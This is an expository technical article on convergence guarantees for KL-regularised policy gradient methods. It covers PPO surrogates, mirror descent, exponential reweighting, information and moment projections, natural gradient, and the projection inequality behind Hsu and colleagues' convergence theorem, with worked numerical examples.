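# Convergence guarantees for KL-regularised policy gradient, and policy classes closed under mixture

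## Background on policies, KL penalties and mirror descent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward which actions to take. The program chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. Training changes this policy gradually. The theoretical question is which of these updates provably reach the best policy, and under what conditions. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) described even the basic facts as little known, including whether the common methods reach a global optimum.

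In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) gave a convergence guarantee for updates that penalise how far the new policy strays from the old one, when the set of allowed policies is "closed under mixture". They added that the guarantee does not extend to the usual form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a very widely used algorithm.

### States, actions and advantages

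The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps away weight γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

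The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward, J(π). The value V_π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones. Their difference is the advantage:

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is in a state than the policy's average action there. The advantages in a state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

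The simplest case is a bandit, which has one state and gives a reward after a single action. Here J(π) is the average reward, and the advantage of an action is its expected reward minus that average. Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A uniform policy has an average reward of 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Bandits are good at exposing faults in algorithms despite their simplicity. One of Hsu and colleagues' test cases is a bandit with up to 100 actions, of which half give no reward, one gives 1 on average and the rest give about 0.5.

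With many states there is an extra difficulty, because a new policy also visits different states. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact identity for the change in reward:

J(π_new) = J(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_new(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s) A_old(s, a)

Here ρ_new(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s under the new policy. Since ρ_new is unknown until the new policy is run, practical methods use ρ_old instead. This gives a surrogate for J that can be estimated from existing data. The surrogate matches J to first order near the old policy but may be very inaccurate further away, which is the reason for limiting the step.

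### Measuring the distance between two policies

The usual measure of the step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Take an old policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and a new one with (0.9, 0.1). In natural logarithms:

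- reverse KL, KL(new ‖ old) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.368
- forward KL, KL(old ‖ new) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

If the new policy gives the second action zero probability, the reverse KL is log 2, about 0.693, while the forward KL is infinite. For small changes, the direction of the KL hardly matters. When the policy moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45), both are about 0.005.

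### From policy gradients to PPO's three surrogates

In practice a policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. A policy-gradient method estimates the slope of J with respect to θ and moves θ uphill. The usual estimate averages

∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) · Â(s, a)

over sampled states and actions, where Â is the advantage as estimated from samples. Actions that turned out better than average become more likely. The gradient gives a direction but no safe distance, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeated steps on the same data often lead to "destructively large policy updates".

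An earlier remedy came from Kakade and Langford in 2002. Their conservative policy iteration moves only part of the way, to a mixture (1 − α)π_old + απ′ of the old policy and a greedier one, and comes with a lower bound on the improvement. The 2015 paper on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) extended this bound to policies that are not mixtures. If L(π_new) is the surrogate, then

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · max_s KL(π_old ‖ π_new), with C = 4Mγ/(1 − γ)²

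where M is the largest absolute advantage. The two sides are equal at the old policy, so a policy that maximises the right-hand side cannot be worse than the old one. The trouble is the size of C. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1 it is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL. The bound is also weaker than it may sound: a sequence of policies can improve at every step and still level off below the best one. As for the direction of the KL, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the bound holds equally with the reverse KL, because either direction limits how far the probabilities themselves can differ.

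TRPO needs a second-order calculation to respect its limit. PPO, from 2017, aims for the same effect with ordinary gradient steps. Write r for the probability ratio π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s). Hsu and colleagues distinguish three versions of the objective, all of them averages E over states and actions sampled from the old policy:

- **Clipped:** E[ min( r Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ) ]
- **Forward-KL:** E[ r Â ] − β KL(π_old ‖ π_θ)
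- **Reverse-KL:** E[ r Â ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_old)

The common term E[ r Â ] is the expected advantage of the new policy's actions, computed from the old policy's samples. The "clip" function replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. With ε = 0.2, once the probability of an action of positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further does not increase the objective. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so the objective still includes the full loss when the policy makes an action of negative advantage more likely.

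A small case shows the difference. Let the old policy be (0.5, 0.5) and let the two actions have advantages 0.5 and −0.5. With ε = 0.2 and β = 1, the objectives take these values:

| New policy | No limit | Clipped | Forward-KL | Reverse-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.400 | 0.100 | −0.111 | 0.032 |

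Both KL objectives rise and then fall, so each has a definite best policy. The clipped objective levels off after rising, so there is no gradient to bring back a policy that has overshot.

Clipping became the standard after Schulman and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The KL penalties, some with a fixed β and some with a β that adjusted during training, scored between 0.62 and 0.74, and the objective with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39. This is decent evidence about those tasks, but they all had continuous actions and Gaussian policies. The comparison also included only forward-KL penalties, although theorists had mostly studied the reverse-KL version. The clipped formula has nonetheless stayed the default,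 and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as the definition of PPO.

### Mirror descent

Theorists prefer the reverse KL because of mirror descent, a general optimisation method that Nemirovski and Yudin published in 1983. The task is to minimise a convex function f over a convex set. (A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph.) Each round has the same steps:

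1. Replace f by its linear approximation at the current point x_k.
2. Add a penalty for distance from x_k, divided by a step size η.
3. Solve the resulting problem, and take the solution as x_{k+1}.
4. Repeat from the new point.

In symbols,

x_{k+1} = argmin_x { ⟨∇f(x_k), x⟩ + (1/η) D(x, x_k) }

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, the sum of coordinate-by-coordinate products. Without the penalty, the linear approximation would send x straight to the edge of the set, far from where the approximation is any good.

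The distance D is a Bregman divergence. One picks a strictly convex function φ and measures how far φ at x lies above its own tangent at y:

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ⟨∇φ(y), x − y⟩

If φ is half the squared length of x, then D is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the method is gradient descent with a projection back onto the set. If φ is the negative entropy Σ x_i log x_i, then for probability distributions D is KL(x ‖ y). This is the reverse KL because the new point comes first. When f is minus the expected advantage in one state, the mirror-descent step is the same as maximising the reverse-KL surrogate with β = 1/η, as Hsu and colleagues show. With finitely many actions, the solution has a simple closed form. This construction does not produce the forward KL, but Vaswani, Bachem and colleagues recover it in *A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement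 learning* (2022) by running mirror ascent on the scores inside a softmax (the function that turns arbitrary scores into probabilities) instead of on the probabilities.

What mirror descent offers is a bound. The textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) proves that after N rounds the average gap between f(x_k) and the minimum is at most

D(x_opt, x_1) / (ηN) + ηG²/2

where x_opt is the best point and, in the KL case, G is the largest absolute entry of any gradient. A small η keeps the second term small but makes the first one slow to shrink. The best compromise gives a gap that falls in proportion to 1/√N.

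The theorem requires f to be convex. It applies directly to a bandit, where the expected reward is linear in the action probabilities. It does not apply directly with several states, because the reinforcement-learning objective is not convex in the policy, as Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*. However, most of the proof does not use f, and it still works if any sequence of bounded vectors replaces the gradients. Reinforcement learning needs a result that allows the vectors to change, because advantages change whenever the policy does. With arbitrary vectors, the proof bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall against one fixed comparator. For d options whose losses lie between −1 and 1, Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, gives a regret bound of √(2T log d) after T rounds. With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 303,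 or 0.03 per round.

### Why KL and not ordinary distance

Euclidean distance depends only on the differences between probabilities, so moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.49, 0.51) is exactly as far as moving from (0.01, 0.99) to (0, 1). But the second move reduces an action's probability to zero, and a policy that never tries an action collects no further evidence about it. The reverse KL is about fifty times as large for the second move as for the first.

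The KL also gives better worst-case guarantees than Euclidean distance when there are many actions. Chewi considers a choice among d actions with losses of at most 1 in size. The vector of losses can have Euclidean length √d, so the number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to d with the Euclidean method. With the KL it grows only with log d, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 actions. The gap is wider with sampling noise. *Stochastic Mirror Descent under Iterate-Dependent Markov Noise* (2026) gives bounds on the number of samples that grow with d² for the Euclidean method and with log d for the KL one. Because these are worst-case guarantees, they do not show that the Euclidean method will be slow on every problem.

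The KL is also convenient for parameterised policies because it depends only on their action probabilities. For example, softmax scores of (0, 0) and (5, 5) are far apart as parameters but give the same policy, so the KL between the two policies is zero.

### Policy classes and closure under mixture

A policy class is the set of policies that a given parameterisation can represent. Take two members p and q and a weight t between 0 and 1. Their mixture in a given state is the distribution

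(1 − t) p(a|s) + t q(a|s)

A class is closed under mixture if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. This is the definition of a convex set, applied to probabilities.

The set of all distributions on three actions is closed under mixture. For example, an equal mixture of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) is (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The same holds for any pair of distributions and any mixture weight. The set is a solid triangle with the three deterministic policies at its corners, and the segment between any two points in the triangle stays inside it.

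Gaussian distributions, the usual choice for continuous actions such as the torque on a robot's joint, are not closed under mixture. The average of two Gaussian densities with standard deviation 1, one centred at −3 and the other at 3, has a peak of height 0.2 near each centre and drops to about 0.004 at zero. A Gaussian has only one peak, so the average is not Gaussian. If the centres are closer, at 0 and 0.5, the average has a single peak, but its shape is still not exactly Gaussian.

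Closure under mixture concerns averages of the policies' probabilities, not of their parameters. Averaging the centres −3 and 3 gives a Gaussian centred at 0, which puts most of its probability where the mixture has almost none. The set of policies that a neural network can produce as its weights vary may have a very complicated shape, and Vaswani and colleagues note that it can be non-convex.

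## What one KL-penalised update does

With finitely many actions, the reverse-KL update has an exact solution. It multiplies the old probability of each action by exp(η × advantage) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This rule is commonly called exponential reweighting or multiplicative weights.

### Solving the reverse-KL update

Take a single state in which the old policy gives every action some probability. The task is to choose the probabilities π(a) that maximise

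Σ_a π(a) A(a) − (1/η) Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / π_old(a) )

subject to Σ_a π(a) = 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ brings the constraint into the objective as an extra term, λ(1 − Σ_a π(a)). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

A(a) − (1/η) [ log( π(a) / π_old(a) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives π_old(a) exp(ηA(a)) times a factor that is the same for every action. The constraint fixes that factor, so

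π_new(a) = π_old(a) exp(ηA(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b π_old(b) exp(ηA(b))

The exponential is always positive, so no probability can come out negative. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

Adding a constant to every advantage multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so the updated policy stays the same. Action values, or rewards in a bandit, can therefore replace advantages. The update multiplies the ratio of two actions' probabilities by exp(η × the difference in their advantages). No finite number of updates changes which actions have zero probability.

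Suppose three actions give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the old policy is uniform and η = 1. The factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(0.5) ≈ 1.649 and exp(1) ≈ 2.718, which sum to 5.367. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506, and the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.66. Rewards in a bandit stay the same from step to step, so the exponents add. After five steps the factors are exp(0), exp(2.5) and exp(5), and the probabilities are 0.006, 0.075 and 0.918.

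With several states, the penalised surrogate is a sum over states, weighted by how often the old policy visits each one. If the policy can set its action probabilities independently in each state, each term can be maximised separately, so the weights don't affect the solution. The solution is then exponential reweighting in every state that the old policy visits. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) derived this closed form for the penalised version of TRPO in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. They noted that this update only approximates a full mirror-descent step on the long-run reward, because the surrogate still weights states by how often the old policy visits them.

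The results of their experiment on a small grid world depended heavily on η. The grid had rewards of 5, 50 and 200, with the largest furthest from the start, and each algorithm ran for 500 rounds of 500 samples. When η was very small, no algorithm reached even the middle reward, and when it was very large, the algorithms settled early on the middle reward and stayed there. At intermediate values, some runs found the path to the largest reward.

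### Solving the forward-KL update

The same method works for the forward KL. The penalty is now β Σ_a π_old(a) log( π_old(a) / π(a) ), and setting the derivative to zero gives

A(a) + β π_old(a) / π(a) = λ, and so π(a) = β π_old(a) / (λ − A(a))

Here λ must be larger than every advantage, and it has no simple formula in general. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) shows that λ lies between the largest value of A(a) + βπ_old(a) and the largest advantage plus β. The sum of the probabilities falls as λ rises, so bisection on that interval finds the λ that makes them sum to 1. In the three-action example with β = 1, using rewards for A, λ lies between 1.333 and 2. Bisection gives λ of about 1.654 and probabilities of 0.202, 0.289 and 0.510.

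This formula is useful in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games such as chess and Go. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves, and at each point it tries the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for actions to which its policy network assigns higher probability and smaller for those it has tried often. Grill and colleagues proved that the resulting visit frequencies approximate the forward-KL solution, with a β that shrinks as the search goes on. Using the exact solution instead improved performance, especially when the program ran only a few simulations per move. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives an intuitive reading of the first equation above, in which value plus bonus is equal for all actions at the solution.

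### Small steps and large steps

The table gives the probabilities of the three actions, in order of reward, after updates from the uniform policy. Throughout, β = 1/η.

| Updates | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| One step, η = 0.1 | 0.317, 0.333, 0.350 | 0.317, 0.333, 0.350 |
| One step, η = 1 | 0.186, 0.307, 0.506 | 0.202, 0.289, 0.510 |
| One step, η = 5 | 0.006, 0.075, 0.918 | 0.062, 0.115, 0.824 |
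| Five steps, η = 1 | 0.006, 0.075, 0.918 | 0.017, 0.082, 0.901 |

For a small η, both solutions multiply each old probability by about 1 + ηA(a). They first differ in the terms of order η², which are twice as large for the forward KL. The solutions agree to first order because both KL divergences are approximately half the average of (r − 1)² under the old policy, where r is the ratio of new to old probability, and differ only from the cubic term onwards.

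Hsu and colleagues show that the difference between the gradients is also proportional to (r − 1)². On common benchmark tasks, they found a correlation close to 1 between the two divergences throughout training. This is good evidence for training runs that keep r near 1, but not for large steps.

When η is large, the reverse KL lets the probability of a poor action fall exponentially with its disadvantage. The forward KL lets it fall only in inverse proportion, because the penalty becomes infinite if any action loses all its probability. At η = 5, the worst action keeps about ten times as much probability under the forward KL as under the reverse KL. The forward-KL policy therefore explores more and gets less reward on average. Five forward-KL steps at η = 1 also lead to a different policy from one step at η = 5, unlike reverse-KL steps, which add up.

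### The update as a projection

So far the policy could take any probabilities at all. Now suppose that it must belong to a restricted class, and write q for the reweighted target π_old(a) exp(ηA(a)) / Z. The class may not contain q. Substituting log q = log π_old + ηA − log Z into the definition of KL(π ‖ q) gives, for any policy π,

KL(π ‖ q) = log Z + KL(π ‖ π_old) − η E_π[A]

where E_π[A] is the average advantage of the actions that π chooses. The term log Z does not depend on π. Minimising the left-hand side is therefore the same as maximising E_π[A] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_old), which is the penalised objective. In other words, the update finds the information projection of q, the member of the class with the smallest KL(π ‖ q). As Hsu and colleagues point out, an algorithm can do this without ever computing q explicitly. If the class is also closed under mixture, the projection satisfies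 an inequality on which the convergence proof depends.

Suppose, for example, that the policy class is restricted by a shared parameter that forces the two worse actions to have equal probability, so every policy has the form (p, p, 1 − 2p). With η = 5, the target (0.006, 0.075, 0.918) is outside this class, and its information projection onto the class is (0.022, 0.022, 0.955). The projection replaces the two unequal probabilities with their geometric mean, √(0.0062 × 0.0754) ≈ 0.0216, and then rescales all three to sum to 1.

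The identity also explains why an unfinished optimisation can still be useful. For the old policy, the average advantage and the penalty are both zero, so KL(π_old ‖ q) = log Z. Any policy with a smaller KL(π ‖ q) must satisfy

η E_π[A] > KL(π ‖ π_old) ≥ 0

Its average advantage in that state is therefore positive, even if it is far from the projection. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, proved a related result for many states. Their target probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), with a temperature τ and no factor for the old policy. They showed that reducing a suitably weighted average over states of the KL to this target is enough for improvement.

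### Moment projection and V-MPO

The moment projection of q is the member π of the class that minimises KL(q ‖ π), whereas the information projection minimises KL(π ‖ q). Minimising KL(q ‖ π) is equivalent to maximising Σ_a q(a) log π(a), which is a maximum-likelihood fit with weights q(a). In the class (p, p, 1 − 2p), the moment projection sets p to the arithmetic mean of q's first two probabilities, which gives (0.041, 0.041, 0.918). Its average reward is 0.939, compared with 0.966 for the information projection. If q belongs to the class, both projections return q.

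Partial progress towards the moment projection does not guarantee a higher average reward. With the same target for η = 5, but any probabilities allowed again, moving from the uniform policy to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) lowers KL(q ‖ π) from 0.794 to 0.715, so the fit to the target improves. But the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and KL(π ‖ q) rises from 1.486 to 1.892.

Chan and colleagues also constructed an example in which reducing KL(q ‖ π) fails to improve the policy, and proved that a large enough reduction does improve it under extra assumptions. The difference in practice was smaller than the theory might suggest. In simple tasks with continuous actions, minimising KL(q ‖ π) led to more exploration but sometimes a worse final policy. They found no significant difference with discrete actions or on a set of standard benchmarks.

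The best-known algorithm of this type is V-MPO, from DeepMind. Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *V-MPO*, first build a target by exponential reweighting and then fit the policy to it by weighted maximum likelihood. (Their η is a temperature and corresponds to β here.) Hsu and colleagues accordingly describe V-MPO as multiplicative weights with a moment projection. This is right about the core of the method, but the full algorithm differs from a state-by-state update in several ways:

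- V-MPO normalises its weights over all the state–action pairs in a batch. States with large positive advantages therefore count for more in the fit, which matters when states share parameters.
- Only the pairs with the highest 50% of advantages enter the fit. Song and colleagues found that this improved learning substantially.
- The temperature adjusts automatically to keep the target within a set KL distance of the old distribution.
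- A separate limit on KL(π_old ‖ π_new) restrains the fitted policy. Without it, a simulated humanoid learned poorly on a task that involved jumping over gaps.

The two projections differ most when the target has several peaks and the policy class can represent only one, as with Gaussian policies. The information projection then tends to settle on a single peak, while the moment projection spreads out to cover them all.

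### Natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. Approximating the KL for a small change Δ in the parameters connects this method to the penalised update.

At the old policy the KL is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero there too. Tomar and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from this: a single ordinary gradient step on the penalised objective is just a plain policy-gradient step, as if there were no penalty. Their algorithm therefore takes several steps on each batch. The first non-zero term in the expansion of the KL, in either direction, is quadratic:

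KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ, where F = E[ ∇log π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ ]

The matrix F is the Fisher information matrix. If g is the gradient of the expected advantage, then the approximate task is to maximise gᵀΔ − (1/2η) ΔᵀFΔ. The solution is

Δ = η F† g

which is the natural policy gradient step. F† is the pseudo-inverse of F, a substitute for the inverse that also works when some changes in the parameters leave the policy unchanged, as happens with softmax scores. (The appendix to Hsu and colleagues' paper prints this step with a minus sign, but going uphill requires a plus.)

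For most policies this is only an approximation. For tabular policies with softmax scores, the natural gradient step and exponential reweighting coincide exactly, at any step size. Hsu and colleagues state this correctly, but the reason they give is wrong. They write that the Fisher matrix is constant in this case. In fact, for one state,

F = diag(π) − ππᵀ

as *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (2022) derives entry by entry. This matrix has π(a)(1 − π(a)) on its diagonal and −π(a)π(b) elsewhere, so it changes whenever the policy does. In the three-action example, the diagonal entries are all 0.222 at the uniform policy. After one update with η = 1 they are 0.152, 0.213 and 0.250.

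The equivalence holds because of a cancellation. The ordinary gradient for the score of action a is π(a)A(a). Since the advantages average to zero under π, the whole gradient equals F times the vector of advantages:

(FA)(a) = π(a)A(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b)A(b) = π(a)A(a)

Applying F† removes F from the gradient, apart from a constant that is the same for every action and does not affect the policy. Each score therefore increases by ηA(a), up to that constant, and each probability is multiplied by exp(ηA(a)) before rescaling. A constant matrix could not cancel F, because F varies with the policy. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that F enters the gradient through the chain rule, because it is also the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores. The mistake does not affect Hsu and colleagues'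 convergence theorem, because its proof does not use the Fisher matrix.

The cancellation affects learning because the factor π(a) makes an ordinary gradient step hardly raise the score of a good action that the policy rarely chooses. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that any nearly deterministic softmax policy, good or bad, has a gradient close to zero. The natural gradient does not have this problem when the advantages are exact. With several states, the ordinary gradient also includes the frequency of visits to each state. The pseudo-inverse cancels that factor too, so the update does not depend on the distribution of starting states, provided that every state can be a starting state. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) makes the same observation for undiscounted problems.

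In a restricted class, F† can no longer recover every advantage. *Advanced Policies* (2020) describes the natural gradient as a weighted least-squares fit. The fit finds the direction v for which ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀv comes closest to the advantages, with more weight on states and actions that occur more often. If the fit is perfect, the policy initially moves exactly as it would under exponential reweighting. Otherwise, it follows the nearest direction available within the class. The update then generally matches the information projection only locally, and the match can break down when η is large.

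## Why closure under mixture gives a convergence bound

A KL-penalised update reweights the old policy towards better actions and then projects the result onto the policy class. The projection could undo the progress made by reweighting. When the class is closed under mixture, this cannot happen, because projecting never increases the KL from any member of the class, including the best one. Summing the progress over many steps gives a convergence bound.

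### The projection inequality

Take one state. Let q be the reweighted target and proj q its information projection onto a closed convex set of distributions. Then every p in the set satisfies

KL(p ‖ proj q) + KL(proj q ‖ q) ≤ KL(p ‖ q)

The second term is never negative, so p is at least as close to the projection as to the target. Squared distances in ordinary geometry obey the same rule, because if q lies outside a convex set, the lines from its projection to q and to any other point of the set meet at 90 degrees or more. Csiszar (1975) proved the KL version in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* and called it an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem. Barak, Hardt and Kale, in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, credit the inequality to Bregman's 1967 work, and Hsu and colleagues call it Bregman's theorem.

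The class (p, p, 1 − 2p) from the previous section is closed under mixture, so it can serve as a check. The target was (0.006, 0.075, 0.918) and the projection was (0.022, 0.022, 0.955). The KL from the best policy, (0, 0, 1), is 0.085 to the target and 0.046 to the projection. The KL from the projection to the target is 0.039. Since 0.046 + 0.039 = 0.085, the two sides of the inequality are equal here. Csiszar shows that equality always holds when the projection lies in the interior of the set, meaning that every line from a member to the projection can be extended slightly past the projection without leaving the set.

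The proof is short:

1. For t between 0 and 1, form the mixture p_t = (1 − t) proj q + t p. The set contains p_t because it is closed under mixture.
2. No member of the set has a smaller KL to q than proj q does. As t rises from 0, KL(p_t ‖ q) therefore cannot start by falling, so its slope at t = 0 is at least zero.
3. Differentiating gives the slope as Σ_a p(a) log( proj q(a) / q(a) ) − KL(proj q ‖ q). The sum is therefore at least KL(proj q ‖ q).
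4. By the definition of KL, the same sum equals KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p ‖ proj q). Substituting this and rearranging gives the inequality.

Only step 1 uses closure under mixture. Without it, p_t might lie outside the class, and then we could infer nothing about p_t from proj q being the best member.

The set must also be topologically closed, meaning it contains all limits of its members. Then a nearest member exists, provided some member is at a finite KL from the target. The set of softmax policies with finite scores is not closed, because their probabilities can approach zero but never reach it. This doesn't matter when every action has its own free score, since the reweighted target is then itself a softmax policy and needs no projection.

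Closure under mixture is also a stronger assumption than the proof needs. The proof applies the inequality only when p is the best policy, so it would be enough for the class to contain the mixtures of that policy with each projection. But nobody knows the best policy or the projections in advance, whereas one can check closure under mixture from the definition of the class.

The kind of averaging has to match the kind of projection. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) extends the inequality to a family of divergences, each with its own type of mixture. For the moment projection, which V-MPO uses, *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) gives an inequality for sets closed under normalised geometric averages instead of ordinary ones. This inequality uses the KL from the projection to p, rather than from p to the projection. When p always chooses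 the same action, that KL is infinite for any policy that sometimes chooses others, so this version cannot simply replace the one above in the convergence proof.

### The convergence theorem, line by line

Theorem A.4 in Hsu and colleagues' appendix allows the payoffs, one for each action, to change arbitrarily from round to round. In reinforcement learning, the payoffs are the advantages in one state. The payoffs in round k are m_k, their absolute size is at most ρ, and π_k is the policy before the update. The comparator p is any fixed member of the class. The proof tracks KL(p ‖ π_k) through each round.

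**Reweighting.** Write q_k for the reweighted target and Z_k for its normalising factor. By the identity from the previous section,

KL(p ‖ q_k) − KL(p ‖ π_k) = log Z_k − η E_p[m_k]

Next comes a bound on Z_k, the average of exp(ηm_k) under π_k. If ηρ ≤ 1, the exponent lies between −1 and 1, where e^x ≤ 1 + x + x². Since also log(1 + x) ≤ x,

log Z_k ≤ η E_{π_k}[m_k] + η² E_{π_k}[m_k²]

Together these give

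KL(p ‖ q_k) ≤ KL(p ‖ π_k) − η( E_p[m_k] − E_{π_k}[m_k] ) + η² E_{π_k}[m_k²]

The bracketed term is the shortfall, the amount by which the comparator beats the current policy in this round. If the shortfall exceeds η times the mean squared payoff, reweighting reduces the KL to the comparator.

In the three-action bandit from the previous section, the best action beats the uniform policy by 0.5, and the mean squared advantage is 0.167. With η = 1, the formula guarantees that the KL falls by at least 0.333. It actually falls by 0.418, from 1.099 to 0.680.

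Projecting q_k cannot move the policy further from the comparator p in KL divergence, because the projection inequality gives KL(p ‖ proj q_k) ≤ KL(p ‖ q_k).

The optimiser may stop before it reaches the exact projection, so the theorem allows an error α such that KL(p ‖ π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(p ‖ proj q_k) + α.

**Summation.** Combining the steps gives, for each round,

η( E_p[m_k] − E_{π_k}[m_k] ) ≤ KL(p ‖ π_k) − KL(p ‖ π_{k+1}) + η² E_{π_k}[m_k²] + α

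Over K rounds the KL terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the first and the last. The last one has a minus sign in front and is never negative, so the proof can drop it. Dividing by ηK gives

average shortfall ≤ ηρ² + α/η + KL(p ‖ π_0)/(ηK)

The rounds in the printed theorem start at 1, but the initial KL is measured from π_0. Numbering the rounds from 0 to K − 1 fixes the mismatch without changing the bound.

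For a uniform initial policy over |A| actions, KL(p ‖ π_0) is at most log|A|. (A closing remark in the appendix puts this limit on KL/(ηK) instead of on KL itself, which is another slip.) If α = 0, the bound becomes ηρ² + log|A|/(ηK). The best step size is η = √(log|A|/K)/ρ, which gives

average shortfall ≤ 2ρ √(log|A|/K)

This choice satisfies ηρ ≤ 1 once K is at least log|A|. With 100 actions, 10,000 rounds and ρ = 1, η is about 0.021 and the bound is 0.043. Chewi's regret bound gives 0.030 for the same case. The bound here is larger by a factor of √2 because it uses the rough inequality e^x ≤ 1 + x + x².

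Reweighting and then projecting is older than PPO. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) prove a similar bound for exact projections onto a convex set, using factors of 1 + η × payoff instead of exponentials. The version for approximate projections comes from Barak and colleagues, whose paper shares an author, Hardt, with the PPO paper. Hsu and colleagues let the step size vary between rounds. In the general bound, they also keep the mean squared payoff under the current policy, which can be much smaller than ρ².

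### What the average says about the final policy

The bound applies to the average over all rounds, and when payoffs change between rounds, the last policy may be worse than that average. In a bandit, the payoffs stay the same and exact updates never lower the policy's expected reward, so the last policy also satisfies the bound.

A bandit in fact allows a much better bound, which comes from keeping the term KL(proj q ‖ q) that the proof above throws away. The previous section expressed this term through the average payoff of the new policy and its KL from the old one. With α = 0, substituting that expression into the projection inequality gives

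η( E_p[m_k] − E_{π_{k+1}}[m_k] ) ≤ KL(p ‖ π_k) − KL(p ‖ π_{k+1})

The left-hand side now contains the shortfall of the new policy, and there is no squared-payoff term. If the payoffs never change, summing over rounds shows that the updated policies have an average shortfall of at most KL(p ‖ π_0)/(ηK), at any step size. With 100 actions and η = 1, 461 rounds are enough to guarantee an average shortfall of at most 0.01, whereas the general bound needs about 184,000 rounds even with its best step size. The general bound includes the ηρ² term because it allows the payoffs to change after the policy has adapted to them.

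### What the error allowance requires

Hsu and colleagues include α because PPO takes a fixed number of stochastic gradient steps per round and does not solve the penalised problem exactly. By their definition, a policy π̃ in the class is an α-approximate projection of q if, for every p in the class,

KL(p ‖ π̃) ≤ KL(p ‖ proj q) + α

Suppose that the class contains all distributions over finitely many actions. Then proj q is q itself, and p can be the policy that always chooses some action a. For this p the condition reads −log π̃(a) ≤ −log q(a) + α, or

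π̃(a) ≥ e^(−α) q(a)

So each action's probability must be at least e^(−α) times its exact updated value. Conversely, if this holds for every action, averaging over actions gives the condition for every p. With α = 0.01, each action must get at least 99% of the probability that the exact update would give it. The condition sets no separate limit on how far a probability may exceed its exact value.

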